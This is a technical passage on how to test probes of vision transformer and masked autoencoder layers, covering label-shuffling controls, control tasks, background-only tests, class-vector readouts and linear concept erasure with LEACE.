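Shuffling the labels across all photographs, in both the training and test sets, removes any link between image and class. All patches from a photograph share its shuffled label. With 1,000 classes, the probe should then reach about 0.1% accuracy on the test set. A higher score suggests a leak, such as patches from the same photograph appearing in both sets.

Shuffling only some of the labels' links to the data can show how well a probe would do from a single shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from the hidden states of language models. Success was more common at some positions in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success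 but removed any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. Their average lead in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

To apply the same idea to photographs, we can group them by average colour and shuffle the labels within each group. Each label keeps roughly the same mix of colours, so the probe's accuracy on the shuffled labels estimates how accurate it could be using colour alone.

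The control needs more than one shuffle, because the spread across shuffles matters as much as the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore divides a probe's lead over its control by the control's spread. A one-point lead is convincing if repeated shuffles differ by 0.1 points, but means little if they differ by a whole point.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe may learn a task by memorising, without the layer having organised the information in a useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn it only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the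 accuracy on the control task, here in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the language model ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

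Photographs don't recur as words do, so a probe trained on a random label for each photograph would learn nothing it could apply to the test set. For some questions, the random labels can be assigned to classes instead. To test whether layer 6 separates animals from objects, the control task would assign each of the 1,000 classes at random to one of two groups. If the probe scores 90% on animals against objects and 85% on the random groups, most of its success may come from recognising individual classes and memorising their group. Even a linear probe has enough capacity for this, since if each class were a single point in 768 dimensions, a linear boundary could reproduce nearly any division of 1,000 classes into two groups.

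This control doesn't help with the 1,000-class task itself, because renaming the classes leaves the task unchanged. An untrained encoder is the better comparison for that task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so that accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A layer can therefore become more selective simply because words, or classes, are harder to identify in it. Reporting both accuracies, and not only their difference, lets readers see when this happens.

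### Probes of different sizes

A curve from a single type of probe may reflect the probe more than the encoder. It is better to run a linear probe, probes with hidden layers of 10, 100 and 1,000 units, and an attentive probe on every layer. If they all perform best at the same layer, the result probably reflects the encoder. If only the linear probe improves in the late layers, those layers may be making existing information easier to read.

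*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Larger probes need limits, though, and popular ways of limiting them don't always work. Narrow hidden layers made Hewitt and Liang's probes more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably do so.

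With 500 training images and 768 features, even a linear probe can normally fit any set of labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new images is informative.

### Photographs without the object

A probe can classify an object by its surroundings, such as a boat by the water around it. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) measured how much the surroundings contribute in a supervised ViT with 32×32-pixel patches. They removed all patches that show the object from the input, then used the model's own classifier to read a class from each remaining patch. The correct class ranked first for 38.7% of background patches, compared with 56.2% when the object was present. When they removed the background instead, the figure for object patches fell from 71.9% to 44.7%.

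An MAE suits this test particularly well because its encoder accepts any subset of patches. The test has to remove the object's patches before layer 1, since background tokens in later layers have already absorbed information about the object. The positions of the missing patches can also reveal the class, because they trace the object's outline. Removing a rectangle around the object reveals less. Removing the same number of random patches then shows how much accuracy falls just because the encoder receives fewer patches.

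Testing on backgrounds shows how well a probe trained on complete photographs predicts the class without the object. Training a new probe on backgrounds shows how much class information they contain.

### New datasets, and ImageNet on both sides

Most MAE studies use ImageNet-1K for both pretraining and probing. People chose its photographs to illustrate one class each, and many show a single large object near the centre. The visible and hidden patches in pretraining therefore often belong to the same object, and many of the 196 patches averaged in probing come from that object. Testing on new ImageNet photographs can't reveal either advantage, because they are framed the same way.

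This framing may be one reason Yang and colleagues' design scored lower on ImageNet after pretraining on web images, although those images also cover different subjects.

A better design trains one MAE on ImageNet and another on ordinary web images, then probes both on ImageNet and on everyday scenes. Scenes contain several objects, so the probe should classify the average of the patch features inside each object's outline, not the whole image. If the classes separate at a similar depth in all four combinations, the result doesn't depend on ImageNet's framing.

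Rankings of whole encoders carry over to other datasets fairly well. Marks and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet predicted how encoders ranked on their other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. The best layer carries over less well. Odonnat and colleagues found that it moved earlier as images became more corrupted, and on Svatko and colleagues' gene benchmark, accuracy generally stayed level or fell with depth. A layer chosen on ImageNet is therefore only a starting point for other images.

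### Low scores

A layer can contain class information even if a probe scores low, because the probe may have used the wrong token. The CLS token is an extreme case because it enters layer 1 as the same vector for every image and has few chances to collect information from the patches in early layers. Its low scores there are very weak evidence about the patches. The type of probe matters as much as the choice of token, as the wide gap between linear and attentive probes at layer 6 shows.

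A high score has the opposite limitation. It shows that a probe can read the class, not that the model uses it.

### Class vectors in supervised models

A supervised ViT offers a more direct view of what it uses, because its last step is a matrix E with one row per class. The model multiplies E by the final CLS token and predicts the class with the highest score. All tokens have the same number of dimensions, so Vilas and colleagues could multiply E by any token x at any layer:

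p = E·x

They scored each result as 1 − r/C, where C is the number of classes and r is the number of classes ranked above the correct one. With 1,000 classes, a token scores 0.99 if the correct class ranks 11th.

The average score rose with depth in all seven ViTs tested. In the last layer of a standard ViT-Base, the correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens. In the version with larger patches, the figure was 60.7%, and blocking attention between patches reduced it to 0.1%. Blocking the patches' attention to the CLS token had no effect. The patches in that model evidently depend on one another, but the model had never run without attention between patches, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar inputs to later layers. Murphy's small ViT, which never had attention, still did well on an easier task.

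Vilas and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each token position and layer. At some layers, the probes predicted the class more accurately than E did. But a token's probe score did not significantly predict how much the model's accuracy depended on that token. They argue that linear probes can detect features the model doesn't use and miss features it does use. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which ranked tokens by gradients from the model's classifier and so used information about its decision directly.

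*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the CLS token of a ViT-Base classifier. After the model was fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer on such images.

An MAE has no class vectors. Each of the 768 rows in its decoder's last matrix predicts a pixel value, not a class such as "beagle". Researchers could instead use the average token of each class or the rows of a trained probe, but both depend on labels the MAE was not trained on, so the result is another probe. An MAE fine-tuned for classification does have class vectors, but fine-tuning also changes the encoder.

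A useful variant is to train a probe on layer 12 and apply it unchanged to earlier layers. A high score at layer 9 would mean that both layers encode the class along similar directions. If the score is low, layer 9 may still encode the class, but along different directions.

### Erasing the class

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors and seeing what changes. One method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier fails. Some studies treat the number of rounds as the number of directions that encode the property. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this count depends on the coordinates.

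In their example, the label depends only on the sign of a number s, and the vector is (s + n, n), where n is unrelated noise. The difference between the coordinates is s, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves only the sum of the coordinates, s + 2n. The sum still gives the correct sign about 65% of the time, so the procedure needs a second round. If the vector were (s, n), one round would be enough, even though both vectors hold the same information.

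LEACE, a newer method, takes the correlations between dimensions into account and removes s from this example in one step:

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all vectors, and W rescales the space so that every direction has the same spread and no two are correlated. P keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ in the rescaled space, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. After LEACE is applied, all classes have the same average. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) uses LEACE to remove viewing conditions from descriptions of places. It calls the goal linear guardedness, meaning that linear classifiers can't recover the labels.

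The averages of ImageNet's 1,000 classes normally differ in all 768 dimensions, so erasing every class with this method would make all vectors identical. The averages of ten classes differ in at most nine directions, so erasing those classes leaves the rest of the vector intact.

### Measuring use in a model that only reconstructs

*LIBERTy* (2026) measures the effect of a concept on a language model as the change in its predictions after erasure. For an MAE, the equivalent is the change in reconstruction error on hidden patches, so the test needs the decoder as well:

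1. Choose ten classes and one encoder layer. Give the encoder 49 visible patches per photograph, as in pretraining.
2. Fit LEACE to all the tokens at that layer, labelling each one with the class of its photograph.
3. On new photographs, replace the tokens with their erased versions and let the remaining encoder layers and the decoder finish the reconstruction.
4. Compare the error on hidden patches with the error after removing other information of the same size.

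The conclusion depends largely on which directions are erased for comparison in the last step. Nine random directions contain only about 1.2% of the variance on average, while the nine class directions may contain far more. Suppose erasing the class directions raises the error from 0.400 to 0.412, while erasing random directions raises it only to 0.401. The class seems important, but if erasing nine other directions with as much variance as the class directions raises the error to 0.411, almost all of the effect comes from the amount of variance removed. Another good comparison erases a different grouping of the same photographs, such as ten groups by average colour.

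Averaging the error over all hidden patches can also obscure an effect. If the encoder uses the class, the error should rise most on hidden parts of the object, especially when few other parts are visible.

An unchanged error would be hard to interpret. In the example with four clouds at the corners of a square, both classes already have the same average, so LEACE removes nothing, and a k-NN probe still classifies every point correctly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear classifiers can often recover a concept after linear erasure. Later layers of the MAE might also recover the class. For this reason, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cautions against treating successful linear erasure as proof that a model has stopped relying on a concept. A new probe on layer 12, after erasure at layer 9, would show whether the class has become readable again.

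A higher error is also hard to interpret. *LIBERTy* used LEACE only on data about disease symptoms, because a patient can lack a symptom, whereas nobody can lack an occupation in the same sense. A photograph of a dog can't lack a class either. Erasure moves its tokens towards the average of ten classes. That average may not resemble any real photograph, and the decoder may fail for that reason alone.

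Exchanging one class for another reduces this problem. For example, one could subtract the average beagle token from the average Dalmatian token and add the result to every token of a beagle photograph. If the MAE uses the breed, its reconstruction of the masked parts of the coat should become more spotted, while a shift of the same length in a random direction should not have that effect.
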